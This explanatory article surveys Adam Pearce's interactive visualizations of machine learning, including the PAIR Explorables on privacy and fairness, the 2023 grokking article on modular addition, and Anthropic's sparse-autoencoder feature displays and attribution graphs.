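# Adam Pearce's interactive visual explanations of neural network internals

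## Who Adam Pearce is and what an interactive explanation does

Adam Pearce makes interactive graphics about machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Much of his work concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots and image recognizers. A neural network turns an input into an answer through a long series of calculations, using numbers set during training. Even its builders often cannot tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Pearce's graphics let readers look at the numbers, or change something and watch what happens. He worked in newspaper graphics before turning to machine learning, spent several years in a Google research group called People + AI Research (PAIR), and now works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

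### From The New York Times to Google and Anthropic

In 2018 Pearce made charts for The New York Times. He describes that year's work in *2018 Chart Diary*, a post on his website. It included a history of same-sex marriage bans, a piece on floodwaters after Hurricane Florence, and a live forecast of the House elections. He credits colleagues throughout the post. On a piece about race and family income, he says, two of them did most of the charting and he joined to animate the dots.

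One project in the diary resembles his later work. He wanted to know whether it pays to buy stocks after prices dip, so he computed the results of a range of trading rules and showed them as heatmaps (grids in which color represents a number) with a date slider.

He left the paper around the end of that year, knowing that the vote-count charts for Arizona, Georgia and Florida after the November elections would be his last breaking news. By May 2020 he was at Google, where he signed *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations* (2020), the announcement of a new series of interactive articles, as "Data Visualization Engineer, PAIR". He was still writing for that series in August 2023. He has since moved to Anthropic, where he has co-authored papers with interactive displays of what goes on inside language models.

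### One training run, shown three ways

An interactive explanation is an article whose reader can change or inspect the thing explained. One example is *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, for which Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) trained a very small network to do clock arithmetic. The network receives two whole numbers between 0 and 66 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 67. For 60 and 10, the right answer is 3.

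The network stores 24 numbers, called weights, for each possible input. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay fixed. Given 60 and 10, the network adds the 24 weights for 60 to the 24 for 10, entry by entry, and changes any negative total to zero. Each of the 24 positions is a neuron, and the resulting value at that position is the neuron's activation. If the fifth weight for 60 were 0.8 and the fifth for 10 were −1.1, the sum would be −0.3 and the fifth neuron's activation would be 0. Replacing the 10 with an 11 may well change the activation, even though the weights stay the same.

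A second set of weights turns activations into an answer, with 24 weights for each of the 67 possible answers. To score an answer, the network multiplies each activation by the matching weight and adds up the products. It then picks the answer with the highest score. This is called a one-layer network because it has only one row of neurons between input and output. It has 2 × 67 × 24 = 3,216 weights, few enough to show them all in a single heatmap.

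Before training, Pearce and his co-authors randomly split the possible pairs of numbers into training data and test data. Over thousands of small steps, the training program adjusts the network's weights so that the right answers to the training pairs score higher. The test pairs never influence the weights and serve only to check whether the network can add pairs it has not practiced on. Plotting the share of right answers in each set at each step gives a chart with two lines.

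As a still picture, that chart shows how well the network was doing at each moment but not what had changed inside it. An author could print heatmaps of the weights beside it, perhaps one from early in training and one from late, but readers would see only the moments the author picked. A film could show all of them, with the weights starting as noise and slowly settling into regular bands of high and low values. To see whether the bands appeared before the test line rose or along with it, a viewer would have to watch both at the right instant, rewinding to try again.

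In the published article, moving the mouse along the chart redraws the heatmap with the weights from that step. The reader can move back and forth over the stretch where the test line starts to climb and check whether the bands appear at the same time as the improvement. The mouse only selects a step and can't alter the training run. Several of Pearce's other articles recompute a model as the reader moves its data around.

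Researchers also have software for examining models, but they bring their own questions to it, while an interactive explanation starts from a question its author has chosen. At the end of Google PAIR's *Measuring Fairness*, for example, Pearce points readers to two such programs, Fairness Indicators and the What-If Tool, for testing their own models. In the article itself, he has already chosen the model, the example and the argument, and the controls let the reader check that argument.

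Interactive explanations and research tools can overlap. Pearce connected Google PAIR's *What Have Language Models Learned?* (July 2021) to BERT, an early language model trained to guess hidden words in Wikipedia articles and books. Readers can type in any sentence, click on a word, and see which words BERT would put in its place. This is close to a research tool, but Pearce also leads readers through prepared comparisons, in which BERT's predictions make people named Elsie older than people named Lauren and give Jim more typically masculine jobs than Jane. He refers readers to a separate programming notebook for comparing two models systematically, because doing so in the article's interface requires keeping careful track of words.

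Pearce acknowledges that this kind of probing has limits. When he asked BERT about men's and women's jobs in each year from 1908 to 2018, the predicted gender gap shrank by about the same amount for every job. In reality, some occupations, such as accounting, went from mostly male to mostly female.

### The PAIR Explorables

Google calls the series AI Explorables, and Google Research describes the articles as "interactive essays". In his announcement, Pearce said they were for people outside the field, who need to be able to question AI systems but find the research presented in dense papers full of formulas. The index page, *Big ideas in machine learning, simply explained*, lists fifteen articles, and Pearce's byline is on at least eleven. He wrote four alone, and in each he thanks more than a dozen colleagues. The credits on the joint articles list names without roles, so readers can't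 tell who wrote the text and who built the graphics. At least one article, *Datasets Have Worldviews*, is not by Pearce; its sole author, Baker (2022), thanks him for help.

Google PAIR's *Why Some Models Leak Data* (December 2020), by Pearce and Ellen Jiang, is the clearest example of an explanation that lets readers change the thing it explains. It opens on a soccer field with 22 players. A model predicts which team would reach a loose ball first at every spot on the field, and the color of each spot shows the prediction. The players' positions are the training data, so when the reader drags a player, the model and the colors update at once. A button hides the players, but it isn't hard to guess from the colors alone where the yellow team's goalkeeper is standing. The reader can then check the guess against the true position.

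Pearce and Jiang then relabel the same 22 points as employees, placed by years of experience and salary. A union might publish a model like this to find out whether a company pays men and women equally. No salaries are published, but the method that found the goalkeeper also reveals what the newest man on the staff earns. Someone who combined the model with start dates from LinkedIn could work out almost everybody's pay. Individual salaries can be recovered because the model is so flexible, with a separate prediction for each of hundreds of small squares, and was trained on only 22 people.

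A cruder model helps up to a point. Two straight lines, one for the men and one for the women, show the broad trend and hide most individuals. But almost all the men in this invented company joined years ago, so the one newcomer's salary strongly affects the slope of the men's line. In an extreme case, nine men have ten years' service and one started today. The best-fitting line passes through the nine men's average salary at ten years and exactly through the newcomer's salary at zero, so anyone who sees the line knows his pay. A $9,000 raise for one of the nine would lift their end of the line by only $1,000. The article's readers see the same effect when they change the salary of someone with a common length of service and the line barely moves.

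This demonstrates a mechanism in a toy model of 22 points. As evidence that large systems also leak data, Pearce and Jiang cite earlier research in which language models had memorized credit card numbers and an outside team reconstructed a face by repeatedly querying a facial recognition service. The main remedy they offer is differential privacy, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any one data point.

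Other articles cover the trade-offs of such protection. In *How randomized response can help collect sensitive information responsibly* (September 2020), also by Pearce and Jiang, students answer a survey about plagiarism after a secret coin flip. Those who get heads report plagiarism regardless of the truth, and the rest answer honestly, so no single confession proves that a student plagiarized. About half of the innocent students get tails and report that they are innocent, so the true share of innocent students is roughly double the reported one. For example, if 40% deny plagiarism, about 80% never did it. Readers can flip the students' coins once, or 200 times to see how far off the estimate tends to be. Weighting the coin toward tails makes the estimate more accurate but gives each student less deniability. Surveying more students improves the estimate without reducing deniability.

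Pearce found a similar trade-off in trained models in *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?* (January 2022). The reader increases the random noise added at each training step and sees how much one outlier can still change the model. He reports that on a standard set of handwritten digits, a model trained on 7,500 examples reaches 90% accuracy only with almost no privacy protection, while one trained on 60,000 can reach 90% with stronger protection than nearly all real deployments use. Privacy protection reduces accuracy most on unusual cases, such as a 1 that slants to the left, and in some image and language models on underrepresented groups of people. *How Federated Learning Protects Privacy* (November 2022), by Nicole Mitchell and Pearce, covers a different protection, in which phones jointly train a spam filter without sending anyone's messages to a server. The reader drags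 the random numbers that mask each phone's contribution and sees that the total stays the same.

The series launched in May 2020 with two articles about fairness, both by Pearce alone. In *Measuring Fairness*, a slider sets how readily an imaginary medical test marks people as sick. Pearce compares two figures for children and adults: the share of sick people who test positive, and the share of positive results that are correct. Because the disease is more common in children, the second figure is higher for them even when the test works equally well for both groups. Suppose the test catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy in each group. If 60 of 100 children are sick, 54 of the 58 positive results are correct, or 93%. If 30 of 100 adults are sick, 27 of 34 are correct, or 79%. The reader can make the test stricter for adults to equalize the second figure, but then it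 misses more sick adults.

No position of the sliders makes both figures equal. Pearce explains in a note that this holds for a model that ranks people by how likely they are to be sick, and that somebody with complete control over both kinds of error could align the two figures. Even that person could not also align a third figure, the share of healthy people who test negative, unless the disease were equally common in both groups.

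The companion piece, *Hidden Bias*, uses simulated student grades to show that hiding gender from a model may not stop it from scoring women lower, because other details about a student can stand in for gender. In one example, giving the model each student's household income makes it fairer, because it can then correct for an interviewer who overrates the rich. *Measuring Diversity* (March 2021), which Pearce wrote with four others, has readers click on shapes to assemble a set that is about 30% green and 35% dots. The best set depends on whether they try to reduce the average miss from these targets or the largest one.

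Two later articles deal with models that look more reliable than they are. *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles* (March 2023), by Nithum Thain, Pearce and two co-authors, lets readers redraw handwritten digits and watch the predictions change. A model trained only on digits can label a shoe a 2 with complete confidence. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowers that confidence, because their predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar images.

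*Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (December 2022), by Astrid Bertrand, Pearce and Thain, starts with two models that tell cats from dogs about equally well. The reader covers parts of a cat photograph with a black box and discovers that one model relies on a watermark in the corner. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction, automate that search and work fairly well at finding the watermark. The reader then sees maps for three "mystery models" and tries to work out what each one relies on before clicking to see the answer. One relies on the animal's color, but its maps highlight the face and body, as a person would hope. Bertrand, Pearce and Thain warn that such maps could lead people to trust a model they should not.

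## Memorization, generalization and the 2023 grokking article

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce and colleagues study networks small enough to show every weight, whereas readers of the saliency article have to guess from the outside what a model relies on. They ask how to tell whether a network has memorized its training examples or found a rule that also works on new ones, and why some networks go from memorizing to generalizing. They have in mind large language models, which can seem to understand the world but might only be repeating pieces of their training text.

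Grokking is a neural network's late shift from memorizing its training data to generalizing. Researchers came across it in 2021, and Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported it in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to divide modulo 97, using half of all possible problems for training. It got nearly all of the training problems right within 1,000 steps. On the other half it made almost no progress for 100,000 steps, so it seemed able only to memorize, but after close to a million steps it got nearly all of those right too.

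### Three digits that matter and 27 that don't

Pearce and his co-authors start with a task whose rule they chose themselves, because it is hard to find out why a network stops memorizing when the rule it eventually learns is also unknown. The input is a random string of 30 binary digits. The correct answer is 1 if the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For example, the answer is 1 for a string that starts with 010 and 0 for one that starts with 000. The remaining 27 digits do not affect the answer.

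The training set has 1,200 strings. The first three digits can take only eight forms, so each form has about 150 examples, which is plenty for learning the rule. But there are more than a billion possible strings, so the 1,200 are almost certainly all different, and a network can also recognize each one by its distracting digits.

At first the network memorizes the training strings. Its accuracy on them climbs while its accuracy on unseen strings stays at the level of guessing, then rises sharply much later. A chart of the loss (a number that is high when the network gives the right answer a low probability) shows the same delay but not its cause. The article's heatmap shows that during memorization, large weights, in dark red and blue, are attached to digits all along the string. By the end, the weights on the 27 distracting digits have faded to gray and the network uses only the first three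 digits.

Weight decay causes the fading. It pushes the network to keep its weights small during training, while the rest of the loss pushes it to give right answers. Once the network has memorized the training strings, better answers can lower the loss very little, but smaller weights can still lower it, and a rule about three digits needs far fewer large weights than memorizing 1,200 strings. The training loss rises slightly before the network generalizes because shrinking the weights makes its answers less confident.

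The picture is so clean partly because the authors penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to push unneeded weights all the way to zero. The more common penalty, on the sum of their squares, produced many small weights and redundant neurons on this task.

The chart shows a sudden drop in the loss on unseen strings, while the heatmap shows most weights changing smoothly over the same steps. Both can happen because each answer depends on a total. Any remaining distracting weights add an accidental amount to that total for each new string, which can make the answer wrong even if the first three digits already have the right effect. The loss on unseen strings falls fast when weight decay removes the last of these weights.

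Nanda, Chan and colleagues had already found this order of events in a transformer that adds modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They deleted the part of the transformer's output that came from the rule it ended up learning, and checked how much worse it did on the training data. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, deleting that part hurt performance more and more, so the network was coming to depend on the rule, but its loss on unseen sums hardly changed. That loss dropped suddenly afterwards, while weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution.

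To show how easily grokking disappears, Pearce and his co-authors trained over a thousand networks on the digit task with different settings, nine for each combination because training is noisy. With too little weight decay, a network memorizes the training data and never generalizes. With a bit more, it memorizes first and generalizes later, which is grokking. With even more, the losses on training and unseen strings fall together, and the network learns the rule without memorizing first. Too much weight decay stops it from learning anything.

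### Addition on a circle

The authors had to find the rule that the 24-neuron network uses to add modulo 67, because they had not chosen it themselves. The bands in the network's heatmap are a first clue. They show that each neuron's weights end up rising and falling several times as the input number goes from 0 to 66. The article also plots each neuron's weights as a line and groups the lines by number of cycles. The waves appear as the network starts to get unseen sums right.

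Waves suit the task because the answers wrap around, as on a clock. To see how a network could use this, the authors gave a smaller network the 67 numbers already placed evenly around a circle, each described by the cosine and sine of its angle. The network only had to learn ten weights connecting those two coordinates to five neurons and ten more connecting the neurons back to the circle. With these 20 weights, it got every sum right.

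The model's weights are few enough to plot as points. Each of the five neurons has an input direction, the part of the circle to which it responds most strongly, and these directions are spread evenly. Each neuron also has an output direction, which turns twice as far as the input direction from one neuron to the next. Lines joining the neurons in order make a pentagon on the input side and a five-pointed star on the output side.

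The doubling produces the remainder of the sum. On a clock face with 67 marks and an arrow from the center to each number, the arrows for 60 and 10 add up to an arrow that points halfway between them. Since 60 is seven marks before 0, the halfway point is at 1.5, and twice 1.5 is 3, the right remainder. Doubling also brings together sums that have the same remainder but different halfway points. Both 0 + 1 and 34 + 34 leave a remainder of 1, but their halfway points, 0.5 and 34, are on opposite sides of the clock. Doubling them gives 1 and 68, which are the same mark.

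The heatmap of the larger network shows no star because the network's weights contain waves of several frequencies. The authors separated them with a discrete Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a neuron's weights follow a wave of each frequency, from 1 to 33 cycles. In the run they show, the neurons fall into four groups, with frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26. When they plotted each group as they had plotted the five neurons, the same stars appeared.

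Readers can watch one of the stars form. At about 45,000 steps, the loss on unseen sums drops after a short plateau. The loss chart shows only the drop, but in the Fourier plot the neurons with frequency 7 abruptly form a star at that moment, and their combined output comes closer to a clean wave. Readers can also click through other runs, where the model ends up with other frequencies and variations of the same method.

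### Why the stars give the right answer

Proving that the method works requires replacing ReLU, which changes negative totals to zero. Pearce and his co-authors square each neuron's total instead, as Gromov (2023) did in *Grokking modular arithmetic* to find weights that solve the problem.

Let ω = 2π/67, the angle between neighboring numbers, and let θ = 2π/5, the angle between neighboring neurons. For inputs a and b, the total at neuron i (numbered 0 to 4) is

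cos(aω − iθ) + cos(bω − iθ) = 2·cos((a−b)ω/2)·cos((a+b)ω/2 − iθ).

To score a possible answer c, the network squares this total, multiplies it by the output weight cos(cω − 2iθ), and adds up the results for the five neurons. The 2 in 2iθ is the doubled turn that makes the star. By the identity cos²(x)·cos(y) = ¼[2cos(y) + cos(2x−y) + cos(2x+y)], each neuron contributes cos²((a−b)ω/2) times

2cos(cω − 2iθ) + cos((a+b−c)ω) + cos((a+b+c)ω − 4iθ).

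The first and last terms differ from neuron to neuron. Over the five neurons their angles are spread evenly around the circle, so each of these terms adds up to zero. The middle term is the same for every neuron, because the doubling of the angle by squaring cancels the doubling in the output weights. The score for c is therefore proportional to

cos²((a−b)ω/2)·cos((a+b−c)ω).

The first factor does not depend on c. The second reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo 67, so the right answer always has the highest score.

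In the 60 + 10 example, the inputs differ by 50, which makes the first factor 0.488. For the correct answer, c = 3, the second factor is the cosine of a full turn, which is 1, so the score is 0.488. Neighboring answers score only slightly lower, with 0.486 for c = 4, while answers on the far side of the circle, such as 36, score about −0.488.

For 43 + 10 the difference is 33, and the two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their arrows nearly cancel. The first factor drops to 0.00055, and the right answer, 53, beats 52 and 54 by only about two millionths. Exact arithmetic would still pick 53, but in a trained network, small errors in the weights could easily exceed this margin, which is nearly 900 times narrower than the one for 60 + 10.

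Using more frequencies solves both problems. A group of neurons with frequency k follows the same formula with kω in place of ω, which rearranges the numbers on the circle. The table gives the two factors for the larger network's four frequencies, with frequency 1 for comparison. The factors are calculated as if the network's neurons squared their totals.

| Frequency | First factor when a − b = 33 | Second factor for an answer one too high or too low |
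|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00055 | 0.996 |
| 4 | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.892 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.792 |
| 26 | 0.672 | −0.763 |

The numbers 43 and 10 are only two marks apart at frequency 4, and the signal there is strong. Frequency 26 best separates the right answer from its neighbors. If the four groups counted equally, their second factors would add up to 4 at the right answer and only 1.85 at each neighbor.

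Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) had described essentially this method two months earlier in *The Clock and the Pizza* and named it the Pizza algorithm. Their formula has the same weak spot for opposite numbers, but uses an absolute value instead of a square. They also measured how much a network needs its extra frequencies. A network that added modulo 59 was 32.8% accurate when cut down to a single circle and 91.4% accurate with three. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed uses a different method, the Clock algorithm, which multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs and does not have this weak spot.

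With ReLU, the unwanted terms do not cancel completely, so the construction is only approximate. In a forum post, *an interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce says the error is small and the overlapping waves make up for it. Gromov found that the weights derived for a squared activation also solve the task with ReLU if the network has more neurons.

The article suggests that grokking may occur because ReLU with weight decay is close enough to the exact solution to draw the network toward the rule, but far enough from it that the network can memorize first. This explanation is plausible, but the proof about squares does not establish it.

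### What the explanation depends on

The training program never adjusted the 3,216 weights in the heatmap directly. When the authors tried that, the network failed to generalize even with weight decay. They had to write at least one of the two grids of weights as the product of two other grids and train those instead. The heatmap shows the product. The generalizing solution uses few frequencies, but its multiplied-out weights are large, so shrinking them directly doesn't seem to push training toward that solution. The choice of which grid to factor also mattered, helping in some setups and hurting in others.

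Regular waves don't prove that a network has generalized, either. One small network, trained without weight decay, began to generalize and then switched to memorizing with periodic weights. Someone who saw only its final heatmap could easily mistake it for a network that had learned to add. Other settings produced networks that generalized, switched to memorizing and then switched back.

The role of weight decay also varies between experiments. Power and colleagues left it out of their million-step run to show how late generalization can come, but found that it more than halved the training data needed on another task. Gromov's networks grokked without it, while those of Nanda and colleagues grokked only with weight decay or another technique against overfitting.

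A network can both memorize and generalize, although the article's title presents the two as alternatives. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) trained networks on data in which some answers were deliberately wrong. The networks could memorize the wrong answers and still solve every unseen problem. Removing the neurons that did the memorizing lowered accuracy on the examples with wrong answers and raised it on those with correct answers.

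Later work on small networks has narrowed down when grokking happens. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained transformers of many sizes on modular division. Among the models that could learn the task, the smaller ones generalized without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. A consistent delay appeared at roughly the size where models start to memorize an equal amount of random data faster than they learn to divide. For the primes 197 and 199, no model size they tried grokked in all ten runs.

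The choice of training examples can matter as much as their number. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports that a specially constructed data split reliably prevented grokking in the setup of Power and colleagues, with the same network, training method and amount of data. Several signs that researchers commonly associate with grokking were not enough to predict it.

### Grokking in language models

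Pearce and his co-authors leave open whether large models grok, and suggest that the largest may be grokking many things at different speeds. They could cite *Omnigrok* (2022), in which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking on images, language and molecules. Grokking is harder to study in language models because they are trained on most of their text only once, and nobody divides that text into practice and test questions. Researchers first have to decide what counts as memorized or new.

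Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved stages of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters (weights). They counted a passage as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stayed low. The model memorized different groups of text at different times, and its scores on related benchmark questions rose only later, with longer delays for harder groups. This is close to what the 2023 article suggested. OLMoE sends each input through a selection of specialized subnetworks, and after memorization the routes for different inputs became more alike. This similarity correlated with benchmark accuracy much better than training loss did, though the comparison covered very few stages.

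Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that Li and colleagues gave each stage some extra training before testing it, so the delay may not come from the original training alone. They also note the lack of a comparison between seen and unseen examples. To make this comparison for grammar, they trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether each preferred, for example, "this sketch" to "this sketches". The models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier for phrases that occurred word for word in the training text than for phrases that did not. The gap did not appear when they divided the same examples at random.

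This is better evidence of a delay, but the effect is weaker. The models may have been trained on other phrases that follow the same grammatical rule, and the delay is tiny compared with the one Power and colleagues saw. Muckatira and colleagues also kept only the five of 67 test sets with a measurable, statistically significant delay, so their result shows that such delays occur but not how common they are.

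Other researchers use "grokking" for different things. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model by trial and error on programming puzzles that it had failed to solve in 128 attempts. After a warm-up with partial credit, its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The curve looks like grokking, but the model was also failing its training puzzles during the plateau, so it had not memorized their solutions first.

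Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that GPT-style models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They say "grokking" begins when that capacity is full and the model has to turn to general patterns. In their experiments this happens as the training set grows, whereas in the 2023 article it happens as training continues on the same data.

The star plots show the rule for addition as it forms, but none of these studies can track a known rule this way inside a large model. Researchers usually work out a measure of the rule from the finished network and then apply it to earlier stages of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which they have demonstrated this most completely.

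Large models have also been found to add in a way that resembles a small model's method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers from 0 to 99. All three represent a number by its position on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and on a straight line for its size, and they combine two numbers using a method related to the Clock algorithm. This gives some support to the article's proposal to explain large models through simpler ones. They studied only trained models, so it remains unknown whether these models learned to add by grokking.

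## Features and attribution graphs in Anthropic's papers

The grokking article showed every weight of a network. The language models in Pearce's Anthropic papers have too many weights for that, so the papers show features, which are units that each tend to respond to one recognizable concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) displays features found inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and Pearce is one of its 26 authors. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) maps how features affect one another, and he is one of eight core contributors among its 27 authors. He is also an author of a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The bylines don't show who built which part, so the displays and the interface are best credited to the teams.

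### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The neurons of a language model often respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, a network with two neurons could represent three concepts if cats activated the first neuron, contracts the second, and bridges both. Neither neuron would have a clear meaning, but the pair would identify the concept. A text about both cats and contracts would look like one about bridges, but such texts are rare. With thousands of neurons there are many more combinations, and most of them interfere with each other very little.

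A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts. It is a second network that rewrites the activations x for one token (a word or piece of a word) as a sum of features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)·‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes using many features at once. Without the length ‖dᵢ‖ in the second term, training could nearly eliminate the penalty by making activations tiny and directions long.

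Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% is missing from the feature displays. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use.

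### Reading the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known display is for a feature labeled 34M/31164353, which is number 31,164,353 in the largest autoencoder. Five text fragments appear under the label, taken from the 20 texts that activate the feature most. One expresses a hope to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, and another compares a different structure to the bridge. The color behind each token runs from white for no activation to orange for the strongest, so the reader can look for what the orange tokens have in common. Clicking the label opens a larger, random sample of texts that activate the feature.

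The random sample matters because the top examples make the feature look more precise than it is. Its strongest activations are nearly all references to the bridge, but Templeton and colleagues found that it also responds weakly to similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each of four features on how well they fit the feature's proposed meaning. The strong activations fit well and the weak ones less so. A feature for transit infrastructure, for example, was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

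Even a random sample of activating texts can't show which relevant texts the Golden Gate Bridge feature misses. As a basic check, the team tried the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, and this feature had the highest average activation every time. They also held the feature at ten times its normal maximum to test its effect on the model's output, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature can influence answers in the expected way, though the test used a level that never occurs in normal use.

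A feature can be very active without mattering much to the answer. Claude 3 Sonnet can name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, which requires getting from Bryant to California to Sacramento. The team switched off the active features one at a time to see which affected the answer most. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects, compared with eight of the top ten ranked by attribution, an estimate of each feature's effect on the answer. An important California feature ranked 97th by activation. The team admits that it picked a favorable example.

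### From a replacement model to a graph

An attribution graph also shows how features affect each other as the model produces an answer. To make one, Ameisen and colleagues first build a replacement model, which is a modified copy of the language model. In a typical layer of the original, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. Both add their results to a running total that later layers use. The replacement model keeps the attention but replaces the neurons with features, which are easier to interpret.

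These features come from a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations at one point in a model, whereas a transcoder learns to predict the output of a block of neurons from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest one for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million features. When it replaced the model's blocks of neurons, the top prediction for the next token matched the original model's in half of the test cases. The test left out easy cases, in which the original model gave its top token a probability of at least 80%.

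Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the team corrects the replacement separately for each prompt. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, which they call "errors". They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the running total. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features work the way the neurons did.

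Freezing these parts makes the effects of features on one another easy to calculate. The arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s)·w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight connecting the two on this prompt. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.3, the arrow has a strength of 0.6. All the arrows into a feature add up to its total input, which determines whether and how strongly it is active. Besides features, the graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and the errors. No arrows lead into the errors, because nothing in the graph explains them.

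### Tracing an acronym through the interface

The main example in *Circuit Tracing* is a prompt that names an invented organization. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model assigns a 99.2% probability to the continuation "DAG". The interface shows each feature at the token where it is active and shows errors as diamonds. Clicking on a node turns it pink and lists its strongest inputs and outputs.

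Clicking on a feature labeled "say DA_" shows its inputs. The largest, at 0.098, comes from a feature for the word "digital", and the next, at 0.083, from one for "analyses". The third largest, at 0.071, is an error, which means part of the explanation is missing. The same panel shows texts that activate the feature, with orange highlights as in the 2024 displays. These texts contain many acronyms such as ERDA and JPDA, which support the label.

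The reader can then follow the feature's outputs toward "DAG", or its inputs back toward the prompt. Clicking a node while holding Ctrl or Cmd pins it to a smaller graph in a separate panel. There the reader can hold G and click several nodes to combine them into a supernode, a group of features that play the same role on this prompt. Three features respond to "Digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here. All three have positive arrows to the same later features, so the authors show them as one box.

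In the finished diagram, three paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features that promote D, A and G in the right positions, and meet at "say DAG". The word "National" has almost no effect. The authors suspect it mainly influences attention, which the graph does not explain.

The simplicity of this diagram depends on choices its authors made. They grouped features by judgment, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a way to automate the grouping. They also left out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features indicating that a prompt is a math problem. They did not measure how much of the model's behavior the simplified diagrams explain.

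Before anyone opens the graph, a program removes the less important nodes. It ignores whether each arrow's strength is positive or negative, and scales the strengths of the arrows entering each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies the strengths along every path from a node to the output and adds up the results to get the node's influence. A path with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of arrows 500-fold, while the graph explains about 20% less of the behavior.

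Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. Some graphs are much smaller. For another invented acronym, IASG, the default setting leaves 55 nodes. A looser setting leaves 236 and raises the completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87. This score is the share of the inputs, weighted by importance, that come from features or tokens rather than errors or deleted nodes.

### What 36 + 59 looks like

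Working out what a feature does from examples of text is hard because nobody can check every possible text. But there are only 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could check them all. Their operand plot is a grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each cell shows how active a feature is on that problem just before Claude 3.5 Haiku gives its answer.

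The shape in the grid shows what the feature computes. A feature for one number appears as a straight line. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, because the sum stays the same along a diagonal. A feature that responds when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 appears as a lattice of dots spaced ten cells apart in both directions.

Using text examples alone, the authors had mistaken a feature of this last kind for one that detects any sum ending in 5, since a number ending in 5 tends to come next in both cases. The plots show the difference, because a feature for all sums ending in 5 would make diagonal stripes that include 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 as well as 6 + 9.

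The model needs such intermediate features because a feature cannot detect a sum in one step. Suppose each number contributes separately to a feature's input, p for the first number and q for the second. Then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the two totals on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

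In the graph for 36 + 59, separate paths compute the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. The features for 6 and 9 activate a feature for "6 + 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Features for the rough size of the two numbers lead to a feature for sums around 92. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. Ameisen and colleagues see this as broadly consistent with the trigonometric method that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other models, though some features, such as one for numbers starting with 9, do not fit a regular wave pattern.

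### Testing the graphs

A graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model may work differently. To test it, the researchers change features in the original model and see whether later features and the answer change as predicted. They usually set a feature to the negative of its normal value, because switching it off often has too little effect.

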